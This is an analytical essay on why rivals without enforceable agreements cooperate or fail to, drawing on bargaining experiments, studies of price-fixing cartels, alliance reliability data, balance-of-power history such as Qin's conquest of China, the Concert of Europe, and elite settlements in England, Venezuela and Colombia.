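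Conversation cut the war rate roughly in half, although nothing the players said was binding. Many pairs agreed to divide the 20 tokens equally, either by giving the declining player all 10 in the first stage or by splitting each stage evenly. An even split in the first stage requires trust, since the rising player can take everything in the second. Declining players answered such an offer with war 66 per cent of the time in the basic version and 31 per cent of the time after a conversation. Merely announcing a plan had no detectable effect in either condition, so conversation seems to have done more than communicate a number.

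But players had little to gain from fighting in the games that allowed conversation. Fighting was worth one token more on average than the best first-stage offer, and a cautious player might prefer a guaranteed 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11. When fighting cost only 1 token, declining players went to war in 65 per cent of the games where they had been offered all 10. Abbink and colleagues didn't test whether conversation would have prevented those wars.

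Playing repeatedly with the same partner also reduced war. This result is compatible with Tingley's because the two games differ in what happens after a fight. In Tingley's game, a fight permanently settled how the prize was divided, so a longer future made victory more valuable. In the Chinese experiment, the pair started afresh after each war, and the loser could respond in the next game. Together, the results fit the theory that a long future supports peace when the loser survives to retaliate, and undermines it when victory is permanent.

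### From students to governments

The stakes in all these games were small. The Chinese students took home about $10 on average, and Tingley's participants took home about $17 or $24 depending on the condition. This matters more for predicting what governments would do than for testing the models' logic. The models' predictions depend on how the payoffs compare, not on how large they are, but a leader who expects a war to kill millions may be far more cautious than a student who might lose a few tokens. The high-cost condition suggests this too, since war broke out in only 8 per cent of games when fighting cost 9 tokens and the declining player was offered all 10 in the first stage.

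Differences in practice make it harder still to apply these results to leaders. Several of the effects were weak or absent until the volunteers had played many games. Leaders can study past wars and take advice, but they can't replay a confrontation with a new opponent until they understand it. It is hard to say whether leaders would behave more as Tingley's students did in the first series, where the length of the future made almost no difference, or as they did in the second.

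The experiments on shifting power by Tingley and by Abbink and colleagues also had only two players, as did McBride and Skaperdas's. They measured peace within a pair. No outsider could exploit a quarrel or be harmed by an agreement, and no third member could join the weaker side. Real cartels face customers and competitors, and their members have kept dealing with one another for years with large sums at stake.

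## Price-fixing cartels

Firms that fix prices are tempted to undercut one another, as in the repeated-game models, but with real money at stake. Cartels usually have few members and experienced managers, and courts usually won't enforce their agreements. The gains can be large. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes how makers of graphite electrodes, which steel mills use to melt scrap, colluded from 1992 to 1997. The price rose by more than 50 per cent in the United States and more than 90 per cent in Canada. American and European authorities fined the firms over $600 million in total.

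Studies of cartels mostly measure how long they last, because it is easier to find out when firms colluded than what they would have charged otherwise. Some cartels meet for years with little effect on prices, while others raise them a lot. In a 1976 study by Paul Eckbo, 19 of 51 cartels charged 200 per cent more than their goods cost to produce and distribute.

### How long cartels last

Across the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, the average cartel lasted about five years, but the distribution of durations has two peaks. Many cartels collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted for decades. The table gives averages from Richard Posner, Joseph Gallo and others they reviewed.

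| Study | Cartels | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Posner | US prosecutions, 1950–69 | 7.5 years |
| Gallo and colleagues | US prosecutions, 1955–97 | 5.4 years |
| Griffin | 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 7.3 years |
| Suslow | 71 international cartels, 1920–39 | 8.3 years |
| Suslow | The 28 of these that the Second World War did not interrupt | 3.7 years |
| Jacquemin and colleagues | 40 legal Japanese export cartels | 10 years |

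Suslow's two figures differ because the longest-lived cartels were the most likely to still be running when the war began. The 43 cartels that the war interrupted had already lasted about 11 years on average.

Researchers must also decide whether to count a cartel that breaks down and re-forms as one cartel or several. Eckbo counted four steel cartels that began between 1926 and 1933, one of which lasted two months. If price wars can help hold a cartel together, as in Green and Porter's model, the four may have been phases of a single cartel that lasted 13 years.

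Five years isn't obviously short for a business arrangement. In American data from 1963 to 1982, more than 60 per cent of firms that entered an industry left it within five years.

### Collapse and prosecution

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. On average, these cartels had seven members and lasted 8.1 years, with durations ranging from one to 29 years.

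The study estimated each cartel's hazard, which is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then:

hazard = baseline hazard × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a feature of the cartel or its circumstances. For a feature that a cartel either has or lacks, exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means cartels with the feature face twice the yearly risk of ending, and a ratio of 0.5 means half the risk.

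Levenstein and Suslow estimated the risk of collapse separately from the risk of prosecution. For collapse, they treated a prosecuted cartel as having survived until its prosecution, since nobody knows how long it would otherwise have lasted.

| Feature | Hazard ratio for collapse | Hazard ratio for prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for compensating members | 0.14 | Not tested |
| Retaliation against cheating | 4.11 | 0.39 |
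| Active trade association | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Each member has its own markets or customers | 0.59* | 0.23 |
| Each additional member | 0.94* | 1.03* |
| Year after 1995 | 4.17 | 4.36 |

*These differences from 1 could easily be due to chance.

A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short of their share, for example because demand had changed. Suppose a cartel without such a plan has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year. If nobody prosecutes it, it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. With a plan, a hazard ratio of 0.14 would cut the yearly risk to 1.4 per cent and raise the chance of lasting ten years to 87 per cent.

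Trade associations helped cartels settle their disputes but left records that prosecutors could use.

Collapse and prosecution are hard to separate. Of the 32 cartels in the collapse group, 17 ended when a member confessed in return for amnesty. Levenstein and Suslow argued that a firm that has already decided to quit will confess at the same time to avoid punishment. Rhône-Poulenc, facing penalties over vitamins, reported a cartel in the feed additive methionine that no longer had much effect on prices, but kept quiet about a profitable one in another chemical, methylglucamine. But amnesty also gives firms a reason to quit, so some of the 17 cartels might have lasted longer without it.

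Only six of the cartels ended mainly because of cheating, and seven because outside competitors grew. The 2006 review found a similar pattern in 19 detailed case studies covering 50 cartel episodes. New competitors were the main cause of just over a third of the breakdowns, and bargaining problems were the main cause of about a quarter. Cheating ended only three episodes. This fits Fearon's argument that agreeing on terms can be as hard as enforcing them. Other studies attribute breakdowns to internal conflict more often, but they tend to count cheating and disputes over shares together.

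In the simple model of collusion, the larger a cartel is, the more patient its members must be to sustain it. The 2010 study found no effect of size on the risk of collapse, perhaps because large groups attempt collusion only when something else, such as a trade association, makes it easier. Patience did seem to matter. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to protect profits it may not survive to collect, and the risk of collapse was more than three times as high when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments.

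*Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a later study of 524 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, gives different evidence for the same idea. Cartels with known dates lasted 6.15 years on average, with a median of five years and a maximum of 41. They were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, which the international study had not found. Financial weakness had no clear effect this time, but the researchers measured it from public companies in the same industry because most cartel members were private.

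### Whether retaliation destroys cartels

Almost all of the 81 international cartels threatened retaliation, but only 19 per cent (about 15) carried it out. The risk of collapse was about four times as high for these cartels as for the others. Retaliation could cause collapse by destroying profits and trust, or it could be a symptom of trouble that would have ended the cartel anyway.

A dispute among European makers of insulated heating pipes supports the second explanation, because it began over what the terms of their deal should be. When the producer Løgstør refused the terms proposed by the market leader, ABB, prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent. The dispute didn't end the cartel, whose members kept meeting in groups of two or three.

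The hazard model can't settle the question, because it records only whether a cartel ever retaliated, not when. A cartel that retaliated in its first year and recovered looks the same as one that retaliated just before it collapsed. The comparison also leaves out threats of retaliation that worked as deterrents and so were never carried out. The estimate is also fragile. When Levenstein and Suslow controlled for industry concentration, which reduced the sample to 57 cartels, the hazard ratio fell to 2.47 and could have been due to chance.

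Retaliation is therefore better evidence that a cartel is in trouble than that punishment destroys cartels. Similarly, a compensation plan may be a sign of a stable cartel rather than the cause of its stability, because firms that trust each other enough to agree on a plan may be less likely to break up anyway.

### Vitamin A and aluminium phosphide

The European Commission found that Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc colluded over vitamin A from 1989 to 1999. Each firm had a sales quota. A firm selling ahead of its quota had to slow its sales so the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from them.

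This rule discourages cheating. Suppose the cartel price is 10 a kilo and a firm secretly sells 5 kilos above its quota at 9.50. It takes in 47.50, but must then buy 5 kilos from the others at 10. That costs it 50, leaving it 2.50 worse off than if it had kept to its quota. The others receive what they would have earned by making the sales themselves. If the firm exceeded its quota only because its customers happened to order more at the full price, it takes in 50 and pays 50, so it breaks even.

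The members therefore don't have to work out whether a firm cheated or was lucky, and the victims have no reason to waive the penalty. But the rule works only if the sales figures are accurate and the firm that oversold agrees to pay.

Cartels work hard to get accurate figures. About 80 per cent of the 81 cartels exchanged information to monitor one another. The pipe makers had their auditors certify each firm's annual sales. Roche checked Japanese export statistics for vitamin B2, which only one cartel member produced in Japan. Makers of citric acid, who colluded from 1991 to 1995, shared monthly sales figures and used a buying rule like the one for vitamin A. Their senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", set the broad terms, and "the sherpas" below them handled daily business. All 81 also held face-to-face meetings, though pricing algorithms may be able to coordinate without them.

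The cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990. Its members set a target price, but a major producer charged much less. Levenstein and Suslow mention no quotas or purchases between members. If a cartel has only a target price, a firm that undercuts that price keeps its gains until the others start a price war.

These two markets also differed in other ways, so the cases don't prove that the buying rule caused the different outcomes. Roche also colluded over vitamin B6, but that cartel ended in 1994 because of outside competition, not because its members failed to coordinate. Chinese producers had raised their share of the market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993.

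Some cartels try to keep other firms out of the market. The pipe makers repeatedly tried to eliminate a competitor, Powerpipe, which then complained to the European Commission. It's unclear how well such tactics work. The 2010 study describes cartels that used them as somewhat less likely to break up, but its estimates suggest they were more likely to, and most of those estimates are too uncertain to rule out chance.

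### Cartels that nobody caught

Most of these figures come from prosecutions, and it isn't obvious which way that distorts them. Some economists thought undetected cartels must last longer, since nobody cuts them short. Others thought the shortest cartels end before anyone notices them.

Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that discovered cartels are a representative sample if every cartel has the same yearly chance of collapse and the same yearly chance of discovery. Their average duration then equals the average for all cartels. If these chances differ from cartel to cartel, the average for discovered cartels is distorted.

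In Harrington and Wei's model, discovered cartels can last longer than the average cartel, because the authorities have more years in which to find the durable ones. Suppose half of all cartels have a 40 per cent chance of collapsing each year and the other half have a 5 per cent chance. If the authorities discover 10 per cent of each kind every year, including those that have just collapsed, the average cartel lasts 4.5 years and the average discovered cartel lasts 5.8. But if cartels differ mainly in how easy they are to discover, discovered cartels last less time than average, because the authorities find the conspicuous ones early and miss many of the rest.

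Using 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985, Harrington and Wei estimated that a cartel has a 17 per cent chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both, which implies an average life of about six years. In most of their calculations, the error in such estimates was less than 20 per cent. Earlier writers had often treated a similar figure, about 15 per cent, as the yearly chance of getting caught. That figure also includes collapse, so the chance of getting caught is probably lower.

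The sample of 81 international cartels has a further bias because it includes only cartels that were active in 1990 or later. A cartel that began in 1975 had to survive for 15 years to be included, which raises the average duration. The sample also exaggerates the jump in the risk of breakup after 1995, since no cartel in it could have ended in the 1970s or 1980s. The longer American record showed no change in the rate of breakup after the Justice Department strengthened its amnesty policy in 1993.

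Prosecution makes it hard to tell how long cartels would last if left alone. In the international sample, cheating and outside competition ended 13 cartels in 654 cartel-years, or about 2 per cent a year. That rate is too low for cartels in general, because those that fell apart early seldom left evidence for a prosecutor.

### When cartels were legal

Finland allowed most cartels until the early 1990s and kept a public register of them, so they can be compared with cartels that operated under the threat of prosecution. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) covers 193 Finnish manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990 and finds at least one nationwide cartel in 134 of them.

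The register didn't follow cartels from year to year, so nobody knows exactly when many of them were active. The researchers therefore used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each industry either has a cartel or doesn't in a given year, and uses the years with evidence to estimate the chances of switching between the two states. They concluded that cartels usually continued once formed, and that nearly all of Finnish manufacturing had cartels by the end of the 1980s. Industries more likely to have a cartel also had higher profit margins, which suggests that the agreements had a real effect.

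Legal status may have helped these cartels last. Some firms probably believed that a court would enforce a registered agreement, but they rarely asked one to, and the cartels mostly policed themselves. Among 71 cartels with detailed records, 30 per cent had rules for monitoring members and 18 per cent had fines.

*An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen) compares the agreements of 898 legal Finnish cartels. In manufacturing, most cartels divided territories or products, often between two firms. Cartels that set quotas needed longer contracts with more rules. Dividing a market is simpler to police because a firm that sells in another's territory is easier to spot than one that sells slightly too much everywhere.

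Legal cartels could also learn from their failures without hiding the evidence. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894 with better ways to check on members. The stronger cartel they formed in 1906 lasted 50 years. Two statistical studies in the 2006 review found that cartels lasted longer when their members had colluded before. At least some early collapses therefore reflect inexperience that firms can overcome.

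## Alliances and great powers

No court will make a state keep its promise to defend an ally, just as no court will enforce a cartel agreement. The state can be more tempted to break its promise than a firm in a cartel, because many people may die if it keeps it and the enemy chooses when it must fight. But alliances are easier to study than cartels, because most of the treaties are on record and governments can't hide a war.

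### How often allies keep their promises

Two studies published in 1980 found that states joined their allies' wars about a quarter of the time. But many treaties require only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to a particular enemy or region. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared what states did with what each treaty required, and found that they kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

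In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended this approach to 2003, and the rate of kept promises fell to 50 per cent overall and was only 41 per cent for defence pacts. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) found in their data that most of the broken promises came after the Second World War. In the table, a test is a war in which a defence pact required a state to help its ally. The rate for the earlier period is calculated from the other two.

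| Period | Tests of defence pacts | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 59 | 61% |
| 1945–2003 | 43 | 14% |
| Whole period | 102 | 41% |

Much of the fall may come from how Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted, rather than from states becoming less reliable. They count a defence pact as kept only if the state fights beside its ally and either loses at least 100 soldiers or sends at least 1,000. They also count each alliance separately, so the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 and 1967 account for ten of the 43 later tests and nine of the broken promises. When El Salvador fought Honduras in 1969, the United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have kept both promises.

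The rules also don't count help that stops short of fighting. In August 1958 China began shelling islands that Taiwan's government held just off the Chinese coast. The United States sent Taiwan missiles and heavy guns, escorted its supply boats and made plans to use nuclear weapons. Taiwan kept the islands, yet under these rules the case counts as a broken American promise. Storm pointed out that the treaty required each side only to "act to meet the common danger", without saying how.

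A more serious objection is that an alliance that deters attack never enters the sample. Suppose there are 1,000 alliances, of which 800 are firm and 200 are shaky. Members of the firm alliances would keep their promises 95 per cent of the time, and members of the shaky ones only 20 per cent of the time. If enemies can roughly tell them apart, they might attack 2 per cent of the firm alliances and 30 per cent of the shaky ones. The allies would then keep their promises in only 36 per cent of the 76 resulting wars, although they would have done so 80 per cent of the time if every alliance had been attacked.

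The records suggest that this effect could be large. Only 19 per cent of the defence alliances in force between 1945 and 2003 were tested by war, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. The American cases do not include NATO because the data cover only wars between states, and NATO's members have invoked their mutual defence clause only once, after a terrorist group's attacks on 11 September 2001.

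Another selection effect makes states look more reliable than they are. Leaders who expect to suffer for breaking a treaty will avoid signing one they don't mean to keep. We can therefore learn little from a high rate of kept promises about the alliances that states wanted but didn't trust one another enough to form. Fearon made the same point about negotiations that never begin.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to break their alliance promises if their power or policymaking process had changed since they signed. This fits the theory that shifts in power undermine agreements. Major powers and non-democracies also broke more promises, and Leeds argued that both lose less by doing so. Nieman and Gibler, writing for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, disagreed about democracy, finding that reliability depends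 on a state's strategic surroundings and its opportunities to break its promises, not on its domestic institutions.

### Leaving in the middle of a war

An ally that joins a war can still abandon its partners before the end. In September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace. Russia's new Bolshevik government made one in March 1918, after three years of heavy losses and two revolutions. In a 2016 study, Alex Weisiger linked such departures to how the war was going on the battlefield.

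An example shows why bad news can break up a coalition quickly. Suppose three allies each gain 10 from victory and lose 10 from defeat, while a separate peace is worth 0. If all three fight on, they have a 65 per cent chance of winning, so staying is worth 3 to each. If one leaves, the chance falls to 45 per cent and staying is worth −1, so the others should leave too. The allies are in a Stag Hunt, and a believable rumour that one of them is negotiating could end the coalition. A lost battle is worse if it cuts the chance of victory to 45 per cent even with all three fighting, because each ally then does better to leave whether or not the others stay.

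An alliance may still win after a member leaves. The United States had entered the First World War in April 1917, and the remaining allies defeated Germany eight months after Russia signed its separate peace.

### Whether states unite against the strongest

Balancing means arming or forming alliances to stop one state from dominating the rest. According to balance-of-power theory, states do this so regularly that attempts at domination fail. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that dominance had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

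Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore brought together eight studies of other international systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, Greece and Persia, Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas, and East Asia before 1900. The book called a system balanced if it had two or more leading powers, but counted an action as balancing only if its purpose was to check a state that might dominate everyone. A king who sided with Assyria against a local enemy was therefore not balancing, because he was helping Assyria, even if he made himself safer for a while.

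*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases covering more than 2,000 years. It reported that one state came to dominate in case after case, which doesn't fit any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. The paper also counted how many decades systems spent balanced or under one leading power, using a larger database that covers most of known international history, and again found no general tendency towards balance.

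A count of decades needs careful reading because it depends on how long each arrangement lasted. If rivals hold one another in check for 200 years and the empire that then conquers them lasts 300, the system will have spent 60 per cent of its time under one power, even though balancing worked for two centuries. Still, people who rely on balancing for protection may lose that protection after a single failure.

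Kaufman and colleagues explained many of the failures as collective action problems. Distant states wait for those on the border to act, and a border state that expects no help may submit in the hope of milder treatment. States may also disagree about who the main threat is. If they join forces against the old dominant power, they may help a new one rise. A conqueror can make these problems worse by paying some states to stay out.

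States can also balance against a rising power by copying its army or administration. But such reforms usually take something from nobles, officials or other powerful people at home, who resist them.

Domination was harder in these cases because expanding empires met new opponents at the edge of the known system, and many couldn't govern what they conquered. In modern Europe, the new opponents were Russia and later the United States. An outside power can therefore restore a balance even if the original members fail to cooperate.

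In 2009 Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni objected that Wohlforth and colleagues had tested too crude a version of balance-of-power theory and that their cases were poor tests of it. They rejected the criticism. They had already argued in their book that leading theorists claimed the theory held in all times and places, so evidence from outside Europe was a fair test.

The two sides partly disagree about what the theory predicts. The empires of Rome and China refute the strong version, that states always prevent domination. Under a weaker version, that a rising power makes others more likely to resist, even a coalition that lost can count as evidence for the theory. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* revisits Nexon's earlier review of four books on this debate, in which he concluded that the strong version fails but a weaker one may survive. The weaker version gives little reassurance to a small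 state, which needs the resistance to succeed.

### How Qin divided its rivals

The states of ancient China kept a balance of power for more than three centuries before losing it. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) describes how five states tried to dominate the others between 656 and 284 BC, and alliances, overexpansion or internal quarrels stopped each of them. Qin, a state on the western edge, was on the defensive for most of this time, and started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC.

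Qin began rebuilding its government in 356 BC. It chose officials by merit instead of birth and made military service universal. It also gave land to registered men and taxed what they grew. Soldiers could win land and honours in battle, and faced torture or death for deserting. Other states had tried similar reforms, but Qin carried them further. Over the next 135 years, Qin started 51 of the 95 wars that involved great powers and won 47 of those 51.

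Qin faced six large states: Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. Their statesmen knew about balancing and called it *hezong*, the policy of uniting the weak against the strong. Yet they responded jointly to Qin's 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin but didn't stop its rise for long.

The six states had their own goals. They fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often attacked a state that was already fighting a neighbour. For decades it wasn't clear that Qin was the main danger. Qi became the leading power in 341 BC, and Qin didn't catch up until 288 BC. Qin could therefore present itself as a useful partner, and it had its own policy, *lianheng*, for keeping its enemies from uniting. The table gives Hui's main examples.

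| Year | Qin's problem | What Qin did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 BC | The two strongest states, Chu and Qi, were allies | Offered Chu 600 *li* of land to leave the alliance, then handed over 6 | Chu attacked Qin in revenge, lost, and gave up more land |
| 284 BC | Qi was its strongest rival | Turned the other states' efforts at balancing against Qi | An alliance crushed Qi, which withdrew into isolation |
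| 279 BC | Zhao might attack while Qin's army was invading Chu | Made peace with Zhao | Qin took the western half of Chu |
| 260 BC | Zhao's army had held out for two years | Bribed Zhao's officials to get its commander dismissed | Zhao suffered a crushing defeat |
| 247 BC | An alliance under a general from Wei had beaten Qin | Bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne | Wei's king dismissed him and the alliance broke up |

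In 279 BC Zhao's leaders made peace with Qin rather than help save Chu. This was reasonable in the short run, because peace spared Zhao a war and the benefit of saving Chu would have gone partly to the other states. Qin attacked Zhao 17 years later, when Chu was much weaker.

Delay was so dangerous because conquest adds to the conqueror's strength. Suppose Qin has a strength of 10 and each of its six rivals has 3. Together the six have 18 and should win. If Qin conquers one rival and gains its strength, the remaining five still have the advantage, with 15 against 13. If Qin conquers a second, it has 16 against 12, and is stronger than the remaining four even if they unite.

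Qin also made sure that its victims couldn't recover, by killing large numbers of enemy soldiers after its victories as well as taking land. Models of repeated dealings assume that a betrayed player survives to retaliate, and Qin's policy undermined that assumption. Han and Wei became so demoralised that they gave up territory without fighting.

By 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and Hui judged that the six states' combined strength no longer matched its own. Ten years later an alliance nevertheless drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. This was the only alliance against Qin with a single commander, which suggests that good coordination could still make up for a lack of strength. Relying on one commander also made the alliance easier to disrupt, because Qin had only one person to remove.

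Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, urged him to conquer the remaining states before they could form another alliance. Qin bribed officials in those states while its armies advanced, and each state fought alone. Han fell in 230 BC, followed by Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi in 221 BC. The king of Qin then became China's first emperor.

The six states' failure to cooperate let Qin conquer them all and rule the whole region. Rivalry among powerful actors therefore protects outsiders and weaker members only while no single actor can defeat the others one by one. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, but the defeated states did not regain lasting independence, because the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire.

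Hui's case, China, is one of the eight in the larger project, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. It shows that a balance of power that has lasted for centuries can fail, but not how likely that is. The outcome depended on Qin's reforms as well as its rivals' divisions, and no one knows whether a less efficient conqueror could have won with the same tricks.

### Why Europe stayed divided

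Europe has the best record of successful balancing. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied five centuries of coalitions and found that European states often united against a power that threatened to dominate the continent, but rarely against the leading sea power. As the sea power grew stronger, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against it, and states were more likely to ally with it than against it.

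Levy and Thompson attributed this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than their rivals' land. This agrees with Jervis's view that the effect of strength depends on whether it threatens others. It may also explain why American dominance after the Cold War provoked so little military balancing. Walt (2026) argued in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that other countries reacted to President Trump's threats just as the theory would predict. The United States had already been dominant for decades, so the threats seem to have mattered more than its power.

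Hui doubted that balancing alone kept Europe divided into separate states. France and the Habsburgs, the early contenders for dominance, hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices instead of building strong administrations. Their armies mutinied when the money ran out, and the two powers could rarely hold what they conquered.

Revolutionary France changed this by introducing conscription, national taxes and promotion by merit, much as Qin had done. By 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. But France's transformation was so sudden that everyone could see the danger, and Britain was determined to resist. Napoleon also found conquered countries harder to absorb than Qin had, because their governments were less developed. Hui's comparison suggests that a slow rise may be more dangerous than a fast one, because other states take longer to agree on who threatens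 them. Preventive war theory implies the opposite, because a rival that sees a sudden rise coming has more reason to attack. A gradual rise may therefore be less likely to start a war but more likely to end in domination.

### The Concert of Europe

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed in November 1815 to keep meeting after their coalition had defeated Napoleon, and they admitted France in 1818. This arrangement, known as the Concert of Europe, kept the peace among the great powers for almost four decades. Such a long peace was unusual. According to *The Past and Future of War*, great powers had been at war 95 per cent of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

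Fear of war and revolution did much to hold the Concert together. More than twenty years of war had killed millions and overturned governments across the continent. Rulers expected another general war to bring more revolutions, so they were willing to accept a wide range of settlements to avoid one.

The terms of the peace also helped. The victors left France with roughly its 1790 borders and soon gave it a seat at their meetings, so the state with the most reason to overturn the settlement also had something to lose. Any of the five powers that tried to grow much stronger at the others' expense in central Europe could expect to face a coalition.

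Regular conferences let the powers settle some disputes before armies moved. When the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, France might have gained a dependent state on its northern border. The five powers negotiated in London and agreed on an independent Belgium under a German prince. In 1839 they guaranteed its neutrality. Because this settlement strengthened none of them, it was easier to trust than a division of the territory would have been.

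The powers also used alliances to restrain one another. During the Greek revolt against Ottoman rule, Britain and France joined Russia in 1827 rather than oppose it, partly so that Russia wouldn't decide the matter alone. The historian Paul Schroeder described alliances of this kind as tools of management. This alliance only partly restrained Russia, which went to war with the Ottoman Empire the next year, but the three powers still agreed on an independent Greece.

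Cooperation among the great powers could be bad for everyone else. Austria crushed a revolution in Naples in 1821 with the approval of Prussia and Russia, and French troops restored the Spanish king's absolute rule in 1823. Britain objected to the French intervention but didn't fight to prevent it.

The Ottoman Empire was the Concert's weak point. The settlement of 1815 didn't cover its lands, and as the empire declined, each power worried about who would gain from its collapse. In July 1853 Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces on the Danube. The other four powers drafted a compromise that Russia accepted, but the Ottoman government demanded changes and the deal failed. The Ottomans declared war in October, and Britain and France joined them against Russia in March 1854.

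Europe's leaders had also changed. The revolutions of 1848 had driven out the Austrian statesman Metternich, one of the Concert's founders. They had also brought Louis-Napoleon, later Napoleon III, to power in France, and he wanted to undo the settlement that had followed his uncle's defeat. Few leaders had lived through the earlier wars as adults. This fits Jervis's expectation that concerts fade, though the Concert lasted far longer than the other two he identified. Those followed the world wars and broke down within about a year, so defeating a common enemy evidently isn't enough to keep the victors together.

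The Crimean War also damaged the trust that had kept Austria and Russia on the same side. Russia had helped Austria put down a Hungarian revolt in 1849, but Austria sided diplomatically with Russia's enemies and threatened to join the war. Russia then stood aside when France and its Italian ally defeated Austria in 1859, and again when Prussia defeated it in 1866. When Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1870–71, no other great power came to France's aid, and the victors founded a German Empire that was soon the strongest state on the continent.

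## Ruling elites and dictatorships

Like cartels and allied states, the leaders of a dictatorship have no court to enforce their bargains. Unlike allied states, they share one capital, one army and one treasury, and whoever seizes those can remove the others for good.

In a 1989 article, the sociologists John Higley and Michael Burton argued that most national elites never solve this problem. They defined a national elite as the people whose positions in powerful organisations, such as governments, armies, companies and unions, let them regularly influence national politics. In a disunited elite, the factions don't trust one another or agree on rules for competing, and each regards losing power as a disaster. In a united elite, factions still fight over policy, but they accept the same rules and expect their rivals to spare them after a defeat.

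Higley and Burton reviewed Western states since about 1500 and concluded that their elites were usually disunited. Most of these states formed when one faction subdued others by force, leaving enemies with good reason to fear each other. Disunity tended to last for generations because no faction could safely be the first to show restraint. Between 1789 and 1958, France went through four republics, two empires, several kings and the Vichy dictatorship, and most of these regimes ended in revolution, a coup or military defeat. Spain, Portugal and most of Latin America had similar histories.

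Higley and Burton recognised three kinds of exception. In some British colonies, including those that became the United States, Canada and Australia, local leaders had practised limited self-government before independence. Elsewhere, some factions formed a coalition that kept winning elections until its opponents stopped trying to overthrow the system, as the Italian Communists had done by the late 1970s. In a few countries, warring factions deliberately made peace.

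This is the broadest evidence that dominant groups tend to stay divided, but it concerns internal peace and doesn't show that divided elites are weak. France, for example, had revolutions or coups in 1830, 1848, 1851 and 1870, yet conquered Algeria and much of Indochina in the same century.

### Elite settlements

Burton and Higley's *Elite Settlements* defines an elite settlement as a broad compromise among previously warring factions that brings political stability. Its four examples are England in 1688–89, Sweden in 1809, Colombia in 1957–58 and Venezuela in 1958.

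When James II became king of England in 1685, most of Parliament was loyal to him. Within three years he had turned almost every powerful group against him. *The 'Revolutionary Settlement' in 17th Century England* (Laws, 2010) recounts how he asked for money to keep an army in peacetime, gave Catholics posts that the law reserved for Protestants, and dissolved Parliament when it resisted. His opponents could still hope to wait out his reign, because his heir was his Protestant daughter Mary. In June 1688 his wife gave birth to a son, who would replace Mary as heir and grow up Catholic.

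Seven leading men from both main parties, the Whigs and the Tories, then invited Mary's Dutch husband, William of Orange, to intervene. He landed with an army in November, many of James's officers deserted, and James fled to France. Parliament offered William and Mary the throne and passed a Bill of Rights that barred monarchs from suspending laws, raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

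Parliament's control over funding made these promises believable. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) point out in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that Parliament controlled military funding and began to vote budgets for only one year at a time. A king who broke the agreement would soon be unable to pay his soldiers.

Laws argues that the settlement was a long process and that the events of 1688–89 were only part of it. Parliament didn't settle the Protestant succession fully until 1701, and the wider struggle ran from at least 1640 to 1720. If so, a single bargain can't explain the stability that followed. The settlement also excluded Catholics, and William fought a war in Ireland to secure it. Supporters of James's family rebelled in Britain in 1715 and 1745.

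Venezuela's settlement followed the fall of a military dictator in January 1958. That October the leaders of three parties signed the Pact of Punto Fijo and promised to respect the coming election and share government posts whoever won. They left out the Communists. One of the three parties quit the government in 1960, but the other two kept competing peacefully, and in 1969 a president handed power to an elected opponent for the first time in the country's history.

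The pact lasted about 40 years and protected its signatories from one another, but it did not protect them from an outsider with popular support. Oil revenue had paid for much of the arrangement, and living standards fell when oil prices fell in the 1980s. Hundreds of people died in riots and the army's response to them in 1989. Hugo Chávez, an army officer, led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998 and replaced the constitution the next year.

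Colombia's settlement had a similar weakness. Its Liberals and Conservatives ended a civil war between their followers by agreeing to alternate the presidency for 16 years and divide public offices equally. The two parties kept the bargain, but in the 1960s guerrilla groups outside it began a decades-long war with the state.

### Whether elite unity explains anything

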